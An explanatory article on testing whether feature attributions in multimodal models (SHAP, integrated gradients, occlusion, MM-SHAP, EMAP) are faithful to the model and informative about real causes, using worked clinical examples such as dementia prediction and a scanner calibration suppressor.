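# Validating feature attributions in multimodal models against known causal structure

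## What attributions, modalities and causal graphs are

A multimodal model makes a single prediction from several kinds of data. Suppose a memory clinic uses one to estimate the probability that a patient will develop dementia within three years, based on a brain scan, a spinal-fluid test and a memory test. The model also gives a number for how much each kind of data contributed to the estimate. The memory test has the largest number, followed by the scan and then the spinal-fluid test. How could the clinic check whether this ranking is right?

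A neurologist could judge whether the ranking makes sense. An engineer could change only the memory score and watch the output. A biologist could compare the ranking with the course of the disease. On the usual account, memory fails late, as a result of changes that the spinal-fluid test detects earlier. These checks can give different results. Validating attributions against known causal structure means doing the second and third kinds of check properly, by comparing the attributions with a mechanism that researchers built into a test model, the measured result of an intervention, or an order of causes that other evidence has already established.

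The clinic is invented, but some published models resemble it. *Explainable AI toward understanding the performance of the top three TADPOLE Challenge methods* describes a model by El-Sappagh and colleagues in which cognitive and functional scores ranked highest for Alzheimer's disease, ahead of spinal-fluid measures of the proteins amyloid and tau. In *Multimodal Cross-Attention Deep Learning for Explainable Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026) combined a scan with seven clinical and demographic variables. The Mini-Mental State Examination, a short general test of cognition, ranked first among the seven. They explained the scan separately, with heat maps, so their result does not rank the test against the scan. In *A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer's disease detection*, however, gene scores ranked first and cognitive tests fourth. These differing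 attributions could all be correct, because models can depend on different inputs.

The accuracy of a model trained on one modality does not show how much a multimodal model relies on that modality. In the single-author preprint *Standardized Comparison of Clinical, Cognitive, Genetic, Neuroimaging, and Fluid Biomarkers*, Choe (2026) trained the same type of classifier on one kind of data at a time, plus age and sex, to predict which of 2,430 people with mild cognitive impairment would progress to Alzheimer's disease within two years. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, cognitive tests reached 0.918, MRI 0.836 and spinal fluid 0.729. Cognitive tests therefore carry a lot of information about near-term decline, but a model with access to all the data might still rely on the MRI scan, and Choe computed no attributions. Otapo, Khodabandelou and colleagues (2026) warn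 in *Leakage-Controlled Multimodal Learning for Diagnosis and Progression Prediction in Alzheimer's Disease Research* that cognitive scores can form part of the diagnostic definition. A model can then get much of the answer directly from its input, which might also explain why cognitive tests came first.

### Attributions, baselines and value functions

A modality is one kind of input data, such as images, text, genetic data or laboratory values. A feature attribution is a number given to an input, or group of inputs, for its contribution to a model's prediction. Attributions can be given to pixels, words or whole modalities. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) separates local attributions, which concern one case, from global ones, which concern the model as a whole. For example, a memory test could dominate the prediction for one patient but matter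 little on average.

An input's contribution is only meaningful relative to a baseline, the value that replaces the input when a method treats it as absent. For images, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests a black image, for which most networks give a near-zero score. Clinical data have no such obvious baseline. A memory score of zero is the worst possible result, so an average score is a more natural choice, though the attribution then measures a patient's distance from the average patient.

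The choice of baseline can decide the result. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, hid some of the tests from a six-modality dementia model and filled the gaps with average values. The hidden tests received no attribution when the baseline was the average patient, but 17.8% of the total when it was a sample of real patients. The attribution was zero in the first case because the filler and the baseline were the same number, so swapping one for the other changed nothing.

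Most models cannot run with an input left blank. A method that asks what the output would be without some of the inputs therefore needs a value function, the rule that says what the model outputs when it has only some of its inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced the widely used SHAP method, define it as a conditional expectation. If $S$ is the set of available inputs and $x_S$ their values, then

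$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

The rule averages the model's output over the values that the missing inputs tend to take in cases like this one. If the scan shows heavy tissue loss and the memory score is missing, the rule fills in scores from patients with similar scans, and most of those scores will be low. This average is hard to estimate, so Lundberg and Lee give two shortcuts. One draws the missing score from all patients, whatever their scans, which assumes that the inputs are independent. The other plugs in the average score, which also assumes that the model is linear.

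Clinical inputs are not independent, so the conditional rule and the independence shortcut can give a scan different values, though both are called SHAP values. If the model ignores the scan, the independence shortcut gives it no credit, but the conditional rule can still give it credit for what it implies about the memory score.

### How three methods obtain their numbers

Occlusion is the simplest attribution method. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of a photograph with a grey square and monitored the classifier's output to see whether it had located the object or was using the surroundings. Moving the square across the picture in fixed steps gives a heat map of the changes, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains. Occlusion can also score a whole modality.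 The scan's score, for example, is the change in the output when the scan is replaced with its baseline.

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, needs a model with gradients, meaning rates at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. The gradient at the patient's own values can mislead. If the risk has already levelled off, it is zero, however far the input has moved the output on the way there. The method therefore walks in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and adds up the gradients along the way:

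$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The attributions then add up to the difference between the outputs at $x$ and $x'$. In practice, 20 to 300 evaluations along the line are enough.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where the problem is to divide a joint payoff among the players. Start with no inputs, add them one by one, and note how much the output changes as each one enters. An input's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which the inputs can enter. For a set $N$ of $n$ inputs,

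$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of input $i$ when the inputs in $S$ are already present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before $i$. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one additive attribution satisfies three conditions: the inputs' values plus a fixed starting value sum to the prediction, an absent input gets zero, and an input's value never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. This result fixes how to average the contributions but takes the value function as given. Users must still choose how to fill in absent inputs, which is where most problems arise, so the result doesn't guarantee that an attribution is correct, although users sometimes treat it as if it did.

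The formula runs over every subset of the inputs. Six modalities have only 64 subsets, so Kamalov could compute the values exactly. With thousands of pixels, one has to estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

### A two-modality example

A hypothetical model estimates the probability of pneumonia from an X-ray image and a short clinical note. Its output is 0.50 with neither modality, 0.70 with the image alone, 0.60 with the note alone and 0.90 with both.

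The separate effects are 0.20 for the image and 0.10 for the text. If they simply added up, the two together would give 0.80. The output is 0.90, and the extra 0.10 is the cross-modal interaction, the part of the prediction that depends on both modalities together and that no separate effect of either can account for. Perhaps a shadow on the image counts for more when the note mentions a fever. There are only two orders in which to add the modalities:

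| Order | Image adds | Text adds |
|---|---|---|
| Image first | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Text first | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The Shapley values, 0.25 and 0.15, sum to 0.40, the full rise from 0.50 to 0.90, and each includes half of the interaction. They don't show that there was an interaction, because a model with separate effects of 0.25 and 0.15 and no interaction would get the same values. Occlusion, which removes one modality at a time from the full input, gives 0.30 and 0.20. These sum to 0.50 because occlusion counts the interaction twice.

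With two modalities, these scores agree on the order, since each puts the image ahead by 0.10, but with three they may not. In the clinic example, the scan and the spinal-fluid test might carry the same information, so that either one, or both, raises the output by 0.20, while the memory test independently adds 0.15. The memory test then ranks last by what each adds alone. It ranks first by Shapley value, with 0.15, because the other two split their 0.20 into 0.10 each. Occlusion gives the scan and the spinal-fluid test nothing, because removing either one leaves the same information in the other. The memory test can therefore rank first merely because the other two overlap. *A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer's disease detection* interprets its own results similarly, explaining that MRI and PET scores correlate strongly, so once the model has one of them, the other adds little.

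Methods can also disagree when both are calculated correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues take a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients attributes the whole change in output, from 0 to 1, to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values. The Shapley calculation gives each input one half, since neither can raise the output without the other. They call the preference for one method over the other "somewhat subjective". The reference used to check an attribution therefore has to measure the same quantity as the method, or a correct attribution will fail the test.

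### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects. Low air pressure makes a barometer fall and also brings storms, so the graph has one arrow from pressure to the barometer and another from pressure to the storm. The missing arrow between the barometer and the storm is also a claim about the world, that neither directly causes the other. *CAGE* (Breuer, Sauter and colleagues, 2024) uses a formal version in which a function determines each variable's value from its direct causes and an outside influence, and no path of arrows leads back to its start.

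An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value rather than observing the value it already has. Someone who pushes a barometer's needle down intervenes on the barometer. In the graph, this removes every arrow into the barometer, because pressure no longer determines the reading. The do-operator denotes an intervention. $P(\text{storm} \mid \text{barometer low})$ is high, while $P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{barometer low}))$ is the ordinary frequency of storms.

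Three positions in a graph matter for reading attributions. A confounder is a common cause of two variables. Across a primary school, shoe size predicts reading skill because older children have bigger feet and read better, so age is the confounder. A mediator lies on the path from a cause to its effect. Overnight frost makes cars skid by forming ice on the road, and grit breaks this connection without changing the weather. A collider is a common effect of two variables. A car may fail to start because of a flat battery or an empty tank. The two faults are independent, but once the driver knows that the car will not start, finding that the battery works makes an empty tank much more likely. Looking only at cases with a given value of the collider creates an association between its causes.

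In the dementia case, a simple graph might run from protein changes to loss of brain tissue and then to poor memory, with tissue loss as the mediator. Age would confound the relationship between tissue volume and memory. The graph is consistent with Choe's explanation for the strength of cognitive tests, which is that they measure the accumulated downstream effects of several disease processes. Breuer and colleagues use a partial order of such variables, which leaves some unranked, in a causal version of the Shapley value.

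One can intervene on the model or on the patient, and it is easy to confuse the two. Anyone with access to the model can raise the memory score in a patient's file and rerun the prediction. The predicted probability of dementia will probably fall, even though nothing has changed in the patient's brain.

### Plausible, faithful, informative

An explanation, such as a feature attribution, can be right in three senses. It is plausible if it convinces its reader, faithful if it correctly describes what the model's output depends on, and informative about the world if it supports a true conclusion about the process that generated the data. Kamalov reports that Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausible from faithful explanations and argue that only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement.

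*Causality in Explainable AI*, a blog post from the healthcare AI research group CHAI, gives two examples of how an explanation's plausibility, its faithfulness to the model and its accuracy about real-world causes can differ. In the first, a model flags a patient as at risk of sepsis, and the explanation gives low blood pressure as the leading factor. A clinician will readily assume that sepsis lowered the pressure, so the explanation is plausible before anyone has checked whether the model depends on blood pressure or why the pressure is low. In the second, a model correctly identifies a brain scan with a tumour, and the explanation tool highlights the eyeball. Radiologists would not find this convincing, but it may well be faithful, since a model can pick up any correlation in its training data. Even if it is faithful, it contains no information about what causes tumours.

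Each sense needs different evidence. Researchers can test plausibility by asking readers, but to test faithfulness they must change the model's inputs or build a model whose workings are known in advance. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it may seem. Brima and colleagues found that the feature rankings from SHAP and integrated gradients correlated at 0.94, which makes it unlikely that the rankings reflect a quirk of one method, but both methods could still share a fault.

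Judging whether an attribution is informative about the world requires knowledge from outside the model and a statement of which conclusion the attribution should support. Haufe and colleagues propose, as a minimum, that an input with non-zero importance should be statistically associated with the outcome. Common methods fail to meet this requirement because they can assign importance to suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the outcome but improve a prediction by cancelling noise in another input. The memory test would easily meet it. Its high rank could support the conclusion that memory scores help to identify who will decline, but would give no reason to think that training patients to score better would prevent dementia.

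## Deciding whether the claim concerns the model or the world

The memory test's high attribution score could support a claim about the model, about patterns among patients, or about causes, and evidence for one may not settle the others. Researchers should therefore write the claim down in a sentence before computing any attributions, because they can usually find some claim that fits the numbers afterwards.

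This step matters because faithful attributions can be badly misleading about the world even when the model and the attribution method both work perfectly, as a small example shows.

### A scan and its calibration record

A hypothetical hospital wants to detect a disease that half of its patients have. The outcome $Y$ is +1 for patients with the disease and -1 for the rest. The scanner drifts from day to day, so a scan reads $Y + D$, where $D$ is the drift. Technicians measure the drift separately and enter it in a calibration record, which reads $D$. The drift is independent of the disease and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 4. The model subtracts the record from the scan:

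$$f = (Y + D) - D = Y.$$

It is always right. The record acts as a suppressor variable by cancelling the noise in the scan.

For a patient with the disease on a day when the drift is 2, the scan reads 3 and the record reads 2. With a baseline of zero for both, the Shapley values are 3 for the scan and -2 for the record, which sum to the output of 1. Integrated gradients gives the same values because the model is linear. In absolute value, the record accounts for 40% of the attribution. If the drift is -2 instead, the scan reads -1, the record reads -2, and the Shapley values are -1 and 2. The record now accounts for two thirds of the attribution, and the scan seems to count against the diagnosis, even though it is the only input that carries any information about the disease by itself.

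Both attributions are faithful. Adding one unit to the record does lower the output by one. But it would be wrong to conclude that the calibration record is a sign of disease.

Conditional Shapley values, which fill in a missing input with values that fit the others, do not solve the problem. A scan of 3 can arise in only two ways: the patient has the disease and the drift is 2, or the patient is healthy and the drift is 4. The first is about 4.5 times as likely, so the expected output given the scan alone is 0.64. Given the record alone it is 0, and given both it is 1. Averaging over the two orders gives

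$$\phi_{\text{scan}} = \tfrac{1}{2}[0.64 + 1] = 0.82, \qquad \phi_{\text{record}} = \tfrac{1}{2}[0 + 0.36] = 0.18.$$

The record still receives attribution because it helps prediction once the scan is known. Disease and drift both affect the scan, which makes it a collider, so knowing its value makes the two statistically dependent. *cc-Shapley* (2026) therefore treats suppression and collider bias as the same phenomenon.

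The attribution would pass a deletion test, which removes highly scored inputs and measures how much worse the model performs. With the record set to zero, the model outputs the raw scan reading, whose sign gives the right diagnosis for only 69% of patients. Retraining without the record would not help, because no model can exceed 69% with the scan alone. Haufe and colleagues point out that deletion tests, like the attribution methods they evaluate, do not properly account for how the inputs depend on one another.

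The answer therefore depends on the claim:

| Claim about the calibration record | True here? | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Editing it changes the model's output | Yes, one unit for one unit | Edit the entry and rerun the model |
| It improves the predictions | Yes, accuracy rises from 69% to 100% | Compare models with and without it |
| By itself, it helps to identify patients with the disease | No | Compare the records of patients with and without the disease |
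| Reducing the drift would prevent disease | No | Recalibrate the scanner and count cases |

### Which methods credit suppressors

Real data contain suppressors too. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need a patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusual. Someone who sees a high attribution for age could easily and mistakenly conclude that the disease becomes more common with age.

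To define a correct explanation, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, distinguish the inputs that influence a model's decision from the inputs that are statistically dependent on the outcome. The second set is

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{dep}} = \{\, d \mid X_d \not\perp Y \,\}.$$

Haufe and colleagues require, at minimum, that every input an explanation marks as important belong to this set, and they call this the statistical association property. In the scan example, both inputs influence the model, but only the scan belongs to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{dep}}$, so any importance assigned to the record is a false positive. Wilming and colleagues treat missing an informative input as a lesser fault, because the model may not use every such input.

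A weakness of the definition is that it considers inputs one at a time. Suppose the outcome is positive exactly when two fair coins land the same way up. Neither coin alone is associated with the outcome, so the definition excludes both, although together they determine it. The definition therefore works best where inputs contribute separately, and it can miss cross-modal interactions, which are a main reason for building multimodal models.

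*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich et al., 2023) analyzes how common methods behave in a general version of the scan example. The noise in the two inputs has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best linear model gives the suppressor a weight of $-c\,s_1/s_2$ times the weight of the informative input. The suppressor's weight is therefore zero only when the noise is uncorrelated. It can be more than twice as large as the informative input's weight, so looking only at the top-ranked inputs does not rule out suppressors.

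Most of the methods they analysed assign importance to the suppressor. These include gradients, integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations, permutation importance (which shuffles an input's values and measures the loss of accuracy) and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one case). Shapley values do too, whether they use the conditional value function or the marginal one (the usual name for the independence shortcut). The few methods that give the suppressor exactly zero importance all use the correlations in the training data.

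The simplest of these is Pattern, which scores an input by its covariance with the model's output. In the scan example, the scan's covariance with the output is 1 and the record's is 0, so Pattern correctly identifies the scan as the input associated with the disease. But Pattern can also credit inputs that the model ignores. If the hospital added to its files a blood test that tracks the disease and left the model unchanged, Pattern would give the blood test a positive score, although editing its result would not change the output. A method can therefore avoid false claims about the world by being less faithful to the model.

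The linear benchmark in *Scrutinizing XAI* tests these differences on 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal that separates the two classes is in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class is in the upper-left and upper-right corners. Any credit assigned to the right half is therefore a false positive. Wilming and colleagues trained linear classifiers at five signal strengths and measured how well each method separated signal pixels from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

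LIME and two permutation methods levelled off at around 0.6, even where the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. SHAP did moderately well, while Pattern and three related methods came close to 1. The permutation methods assigned more importance to the corner with only the distractor than to the corner with only the signal.

The benchmark confirms that the problem persists with 64 inputs, but its ranking of methods needs careful interpretation. It scores methods against the pattern of signal in the data, which is what the Pattern method estimates. A high score shows that a method finds pixels associated with the class, but provides little evidence about whether the method describes the classifier.

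### An attempt to reduce the false positives

Pattern is limited to linear models and gives one set of scores for a whole dataset. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends it to single cases and non-linear models. The paper's method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear approximation to the model around the case, as LIME does. It then weights real training cases by their similarity to that case and calculates how strongly each input varies with the approximation's output. An input that merely cancels noise should vary with it very little.

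They first tested PatternLocal on images with planted shapes. In some images, smoothed background noise turned background pixels into suppressors. PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, and when the shapes moved and rotated. With moving shapes and smoothed noise, however, it did no better than simple edge filters, and sometimes did worse. An edge filter finds outlines in an image without using the model, so its scores can't be faithful to the model, however well they match the ground truth.

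The second test used brain scans with artificial lesions. Lower is better for both measures below. Distance is how far the attribution lies from the lesions, and the share outside is the fraction of the attribution that falls on healthy tissue.

| Method | Distance, all scores | Share outside, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Share outside, scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
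| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |

These numbers do not support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks. With all scores included, PatternLocal beat only LIME among the eight alternatives. Gjølbye and colleagues suspect that many low scores spread across the image inflated its error, and they consider the comparison using only scores above 0.9 more realistic. PatternLocal had the smallest distance in that comparison, but 83% of its attribution still fell outside the lesions. Integrated gradients placed less outside the lesions, 54%, though its results varied greatly between scans.

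They also tuned the adjustable methods to minimise the distance between their attributions and the known lesions. A hospital couldn't do this with real scans, because it would need to know the right attribution in advance. PatternLocal is a promising way to reduce one kind of false positive, but its high-scoring regions still need independent confirmation.

### Does the model use the record?

One could reply that an attribution crediting the record is not a false positive. The model's output does depend on the record, and an engineer who dropped it as irrelevant would ruin the model.

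Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the inputs a model uses, but they question what "using" an input means. In the scan example, the output always equals $Y$, so it is statistically independent of the record. If the scanner drifts by one unit, the scan and the record both rise by one and the output stays the same. The output changes only when someone edits one entry without the other. The model therefore depends on the recorded number even though its output is insensitive to the drift that number measures.

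I think the reply is right about the model, but it does not justify the conclusions people often want to draw. A regulator who finds that a hiring model puts weight on sex may suspect discrimination, for example, but Haufe and colleagues note that the model could be using sex to remove an irrelevant difference from another input, which would make its output less dependent on sex. *Feature salience* (2026) makes a similar point about watermarks in images. Attributions alone can't show whether a model uses a watermark only to cancel noise, in which case it may work just as well on images without one, or as a shortcut to the answer, in which case it may fail on them.

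The dispute over value functions depends on the same distinction. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum defend the marginal value function. They argue that replacing an input is an intervention on the model, so the replacement should not depend on the other inputs. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's shortcut is the correct calculation, and the conditional value function wrongly assigns credit to inputs that the model does not use.

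According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite view because the marginal value function evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. In the scan example, it can combine a scan of 3 with a record of -2, for which the model outputs 5, although the outcome is always +1 or -1. This is harmless when the model is a simple subtraction, but a neural network has not been trained on such combinations, so its output for them could be almost anything.

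*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither value function is better in general, and that the choice depends on whether the application needs an explanation that is true to the model or true to the data. This seems the most sensible position, but "true to the data" overstates what conditional values provide. They respect the correlations between inputs, yet they still assigned 0.18 to the calibration record.

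According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program, default to marginal values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), however, describes the conditional version as standard. A written claim should therefore name the value function, since "SHAP value" alone could mean either.

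### Other reasons why faithful attributions mislead

An input can be associated with the outcome and still mislead. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, demonstrated this with a simulated model of kidney disease in hospital patients. They knew the true causes because they had generated the data themselves. The model used smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescriptions. It was well calibrated and scored 0.80 on the scale where 0.5 is chance, so its performance gave no hint of a problem. Its SHAP values would nevertheless have misled anyone looking for causes:

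- Insulin had the strongest association with the outcome, although it had no effect on kidney disease. Diabetes caused both the disease and the prescriptions, and the model had no information about diabetes. This is confounding, and a doctor who stopped prescribing insulin as a result could seriously harm patients.
- Smoking came last, although it was a cause of the disease. It acted through high blood pressure, and once the model had the blood pressure, smoking added little.
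- Older patients had lower predicted risks, although age increased the risk in the simulation. Age and kidney disease both led to hospital admission, so restricting the data to hospital patients selected on a collider and reversed the association.

Insulin would pass the statistical association test, which shows why Haufe and colleagues call that property necessary but not sufficient.

Inputs can also be effects of the outcome. A model can use effects as readily as causes, and effects often predict better because they are closer to what the model has to detect. A fever can be strong evidence of an infection, but lowering the temperature does not remove the infection. The same applies to poor memory in dementia, and the problem is worse when an input also helps to define the diagnosis.

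Redundant modalities cause the opposite error, making an informative modality look irrelevant. If the clinic's scan and spinal-fluid test provide the same information, a model can use the scan alone, and a faithful attribution then assigns zero to the spinal-fluid test. That zero is not evidence that the test is unrelated to the disease, and another equally accurate model might use the test instead of the scan.

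Finally, the model may be inaccurate. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) warns that a variable's importance in an inaccurate model may not reflect its importance in the process that generated the data. Accuracy is worth checking first, but the kidney example shows that it is not enough.

### Evidence that connects the model to its subject

The philosopher Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), argues that the main obstacle to learning from a model is often a lack of evidence connecting it to its subject, rather than the model's complexity. She calls this "link uncertainty". One of her examples is a model that classifies skin lesions, where link uncertainty is low because doctors already have good evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to cancer. It is much higher for a model built to predict sexual orientation from photographs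 of faces, because there is little independent evidence connecting facial appearance to sexual orientation, however accurate the predictions are.

In the scan example, the connection comes from knowing how the scanner drifts and how technicians measure the drift. The attribution alone doesn't show whether the record's 40% is a correction for noise or a symptom. To recognise it as a correction, a reader needs this knowledge of the scanner and also has to know that the model subtracts the record. Sullivan's argument therefore adds a requirement to faithfulness rather than replacing it.

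*Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, König, Molnar and Tejero-Cantero, 2024) explains how researchers can meet part of this requirement. The individual weights of a neural network usually don't represent anything in the world, but a well-trained model as a whole can approximate a property of the data, such as the average outcome for patients with given inputs. The paper recommends that researchers start with a question about the data and express it as a quantity they could calculate from an ideal model. They can then estimate that quantity from the actual model and state the uncertainty. The estimate describes associations, and causal conclusions need further assumptions.

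Quantifying the uncertainty in estimates of conditional Shapley values is still difficult. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that shapr and xplainfi, two packages that estimate these values, do not provide confidence intervals with established guarantees.

This approach separates whether the calibration record helps to identify the disease by itself from whether it helps once the scan is known. By itself, the record does not help, because the average outcome is 0 whatever the record's value. When the patient's scan is known to read 3, adding the record raises the expected outcome by 0.36, from 0.64 to 1. The conditional Shapley value of 0.18 is the average of 0 and 0.36, so it mixes two effects that a researcher would usually want to keep apart.

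## Computing attributions across different kinds of data

The calibration example had two inputs, each a single number on the same scale. A real multimodal model may take thousands of pixels, a few hundred words and several blood values. Anyone who says that it relies more on the scan than on the report has to decide what counts as one input, what replaces an absent input, which output to measure and how to add up the scores. Each of these decisions can reverse the ranking of the modalities, even though the model stays the same.

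### Unit, baseline and output scale

The unit of attribution can be a pixel, an image region, a token (a word or part of a word), a gene or a whole modality. Suppose two image regions and a phrase in a note all indicate the same finding, and any one of them is enough to raise a model's output by 0.30. The phrase also adds a separate 0.05. With the two regions and the phrase as units, Shapley values divide the 0.30 three ways, so the image gets 0.20 and the text 0.15. With whole modalities as units, they divide it two ways, so the image gets 0.15 and the text 0.20. Both calculations are correct, so the unit has to match the claim, and a claim about the scan as a whole needs the whole scan as its unit.

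The choice of baseline can have the same effect. Suppose a risk score adds one point for each unit of tissue loss on a scan and one for each error on a memory test, and a patient has 6 units of loss and 5 errors. With a baseline of zero, the scan contributes 6 points and the test 5. If the baseline is an average patient with 3 units of loss and 1 error, the scan contributes 3 and the test 4. Another problem is that blacking out part of an image is not equivalent to masking a word. Many text models are trained on text with masked words, but a photograph with black squares may be unlike anything in an image model's training data. Part of the image's score may then come from the model's response to the squares themselves.

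The output can be a probability $p$ or its log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. If the image raises one patient's probability from 0.50 to 0.70 and the text raises another's from 0.90 to 0.99, the image has the larger effect in probability, 0.20 against 0.09. But the text has the larger effect in log-odds, 2.40 against 0.85.

The scale also determines how much interaction there is. In the pneumonia example from the first section, the interaction was 0.10 in probability, a quarter of the total rise. In log-odds, the image adds 0.85, the note 0.41 and the interaction 0.94, which is 43% of the rise. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) scores the logarithm of the risk in a model of brain tumour survival, because taking the exponential would create interactions that the network never learned. For instance, if two modalities add 0.4 and 0.6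 to the log-risk with no interaction, about 24% of the rise in the risk itself looks like interaction.

### Adding up the scores

Suppose three image regions score +0.30, -0.28 and +0.02, and the only text token scores +0.20. If we compare the modalities by ignoring the signs, the image has 0.30 + 0.28 + 0.02 = 0.60 and the text has 0.20, so the image's share is 0.60 of 0.80, or 75%. If we keep the signs, the image has 0.30 - 0.28 + 0.02 = 0.04, which is about 17% of the total of 0.24.

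The 75% measures how much the image's regions pushed the output in either direction, and the 17% measures how far the image as a whole moved it. Writing only that the image "contributed most" uses the first meaning without stating it. Net shares become absurd when modalities push the output in opposite directions. With +0.21 for the image and -0.20 for the text, the image's share is 2,100%, so it is better to report net scores as signed numbers.

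Absolute totals also depend on how finely one divides the image. Splitting the region that scored +0.02 into two halves that score +0.12 and -0.10 raises the image's absolute total to 0.80 and its share to 80%. When the parts' scores add up to the score of the whole, a finer division can raise the absolute total but never lower it.

MM-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) introduced in *MM-SHAP*, uses absolute totals. It treats every image patch and text token as a player, masks different subsets of them, and estimates each one's Shapley value from the changes in the model's output. The text's share is then

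$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|},$$

and the image has the rest. This gives a score for one prediction, and the average over many predictions describes a dataset. To limit the effect of the division into units, Parcalabescu and Frank matched the number of patches to the length of the text, which gave 16 patches in most cases.

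MM-SHAP is designed to work without accuracy. If a model answers a question wrongly both with and without the image, its accuracy doesn't change, even if the image caused the error. The two measures can differ considerably. LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images, got 72.5% right with both modalities, 31% without the image and 8% without the question. By accuracy, the question matters more, but MM-SHAP gave the text 51.5%, almost an even split. These results are compatible because removing the question can ruin the answers even if the two modalities move the output by similar amounts.

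Parcalabescu and Frank also cite the score's stability as evidence for it. When a counting test used less common numbers, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 69.2% to 42.6%, while the text's share fell only from 47.3% to 46.4%. But a score that responded only weakly to the model's behaviour would also be stable, so this evidence doesn't settle whether the shares are right.

Sampling error is another concern because MM-SHAP estimates the Shapley values for a typical caption and picture, with about 40 units, from about 81 masked subsets. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the errors average out over a dataset. Errors in signed scores do, but MM-SHAP takes absolute values first, so errors in both directions become positive and averaging doesn't remove them. This could inflate the score most for a modality with many nearly irrelevant units.

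### Separating interactions from single modalities

MM-SHAP does not report interactions separately, because Shapley values divide them among the inputs. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a method that reports separate signed terms for the image, the text and their interaction. Several other methods also try to separate the interaction.

EMAP, from Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, removes the interactions from a model's predictions to see whether accuracy suffers. A model is additive if its output is a function of the text plus a function of the image, $f(t,v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v)$. EMAP runs the trained model on every pairing of the $N$ texts and $N$ images in a dataset, including pairs that don't belong together, and computes

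$$\hat f(t_i, v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(t_i, v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(t_j, v_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j, v_k).$$

The first term is the average output for this text, and the second is the average output for this image. The third is the overall average, which is subtracted because the first two terms both include it. The result is the model's projection onto additive functions, meaning the additive function closest to the model in squared error over the $N^2$ pairs. It does not assign scores to words, pixels or modalities.

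In Hessel and Lee's worked example with three text-image pairs, the model's output for the first pair is -1.3. Its outputs average -0.4 for that pair's text across all images, 0.2 for its image across all texts, and 0.6 across all pairings, so the additive version is -0.4 + 0.2 - 0.6 = -0.8. The other two outputs change from 3.0 to 2.1 and from 0.7 to 0.5. No output changes sign, so all three classifications stay the same, although part of each original score came from interaction. EMAP can therefore show that interactions don't improve accuracy on a dataset even though the model computes them.

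*DIME* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) splits one prediction into an additive part and the remainder, the interaction part that EMAP removes, using the same averages over a sample of cases as EMAP. It then fits LIME's linear model to each part, one modality at a time, which gives four sets of feature scores when the input is an image and a text. In one example, a model correctly answers "glass" when asked what a table is made of. The additive part highlights a bottle, a wine glass and the table, all of which are glass, but the interaction part highlights only the table, the object the question is about.

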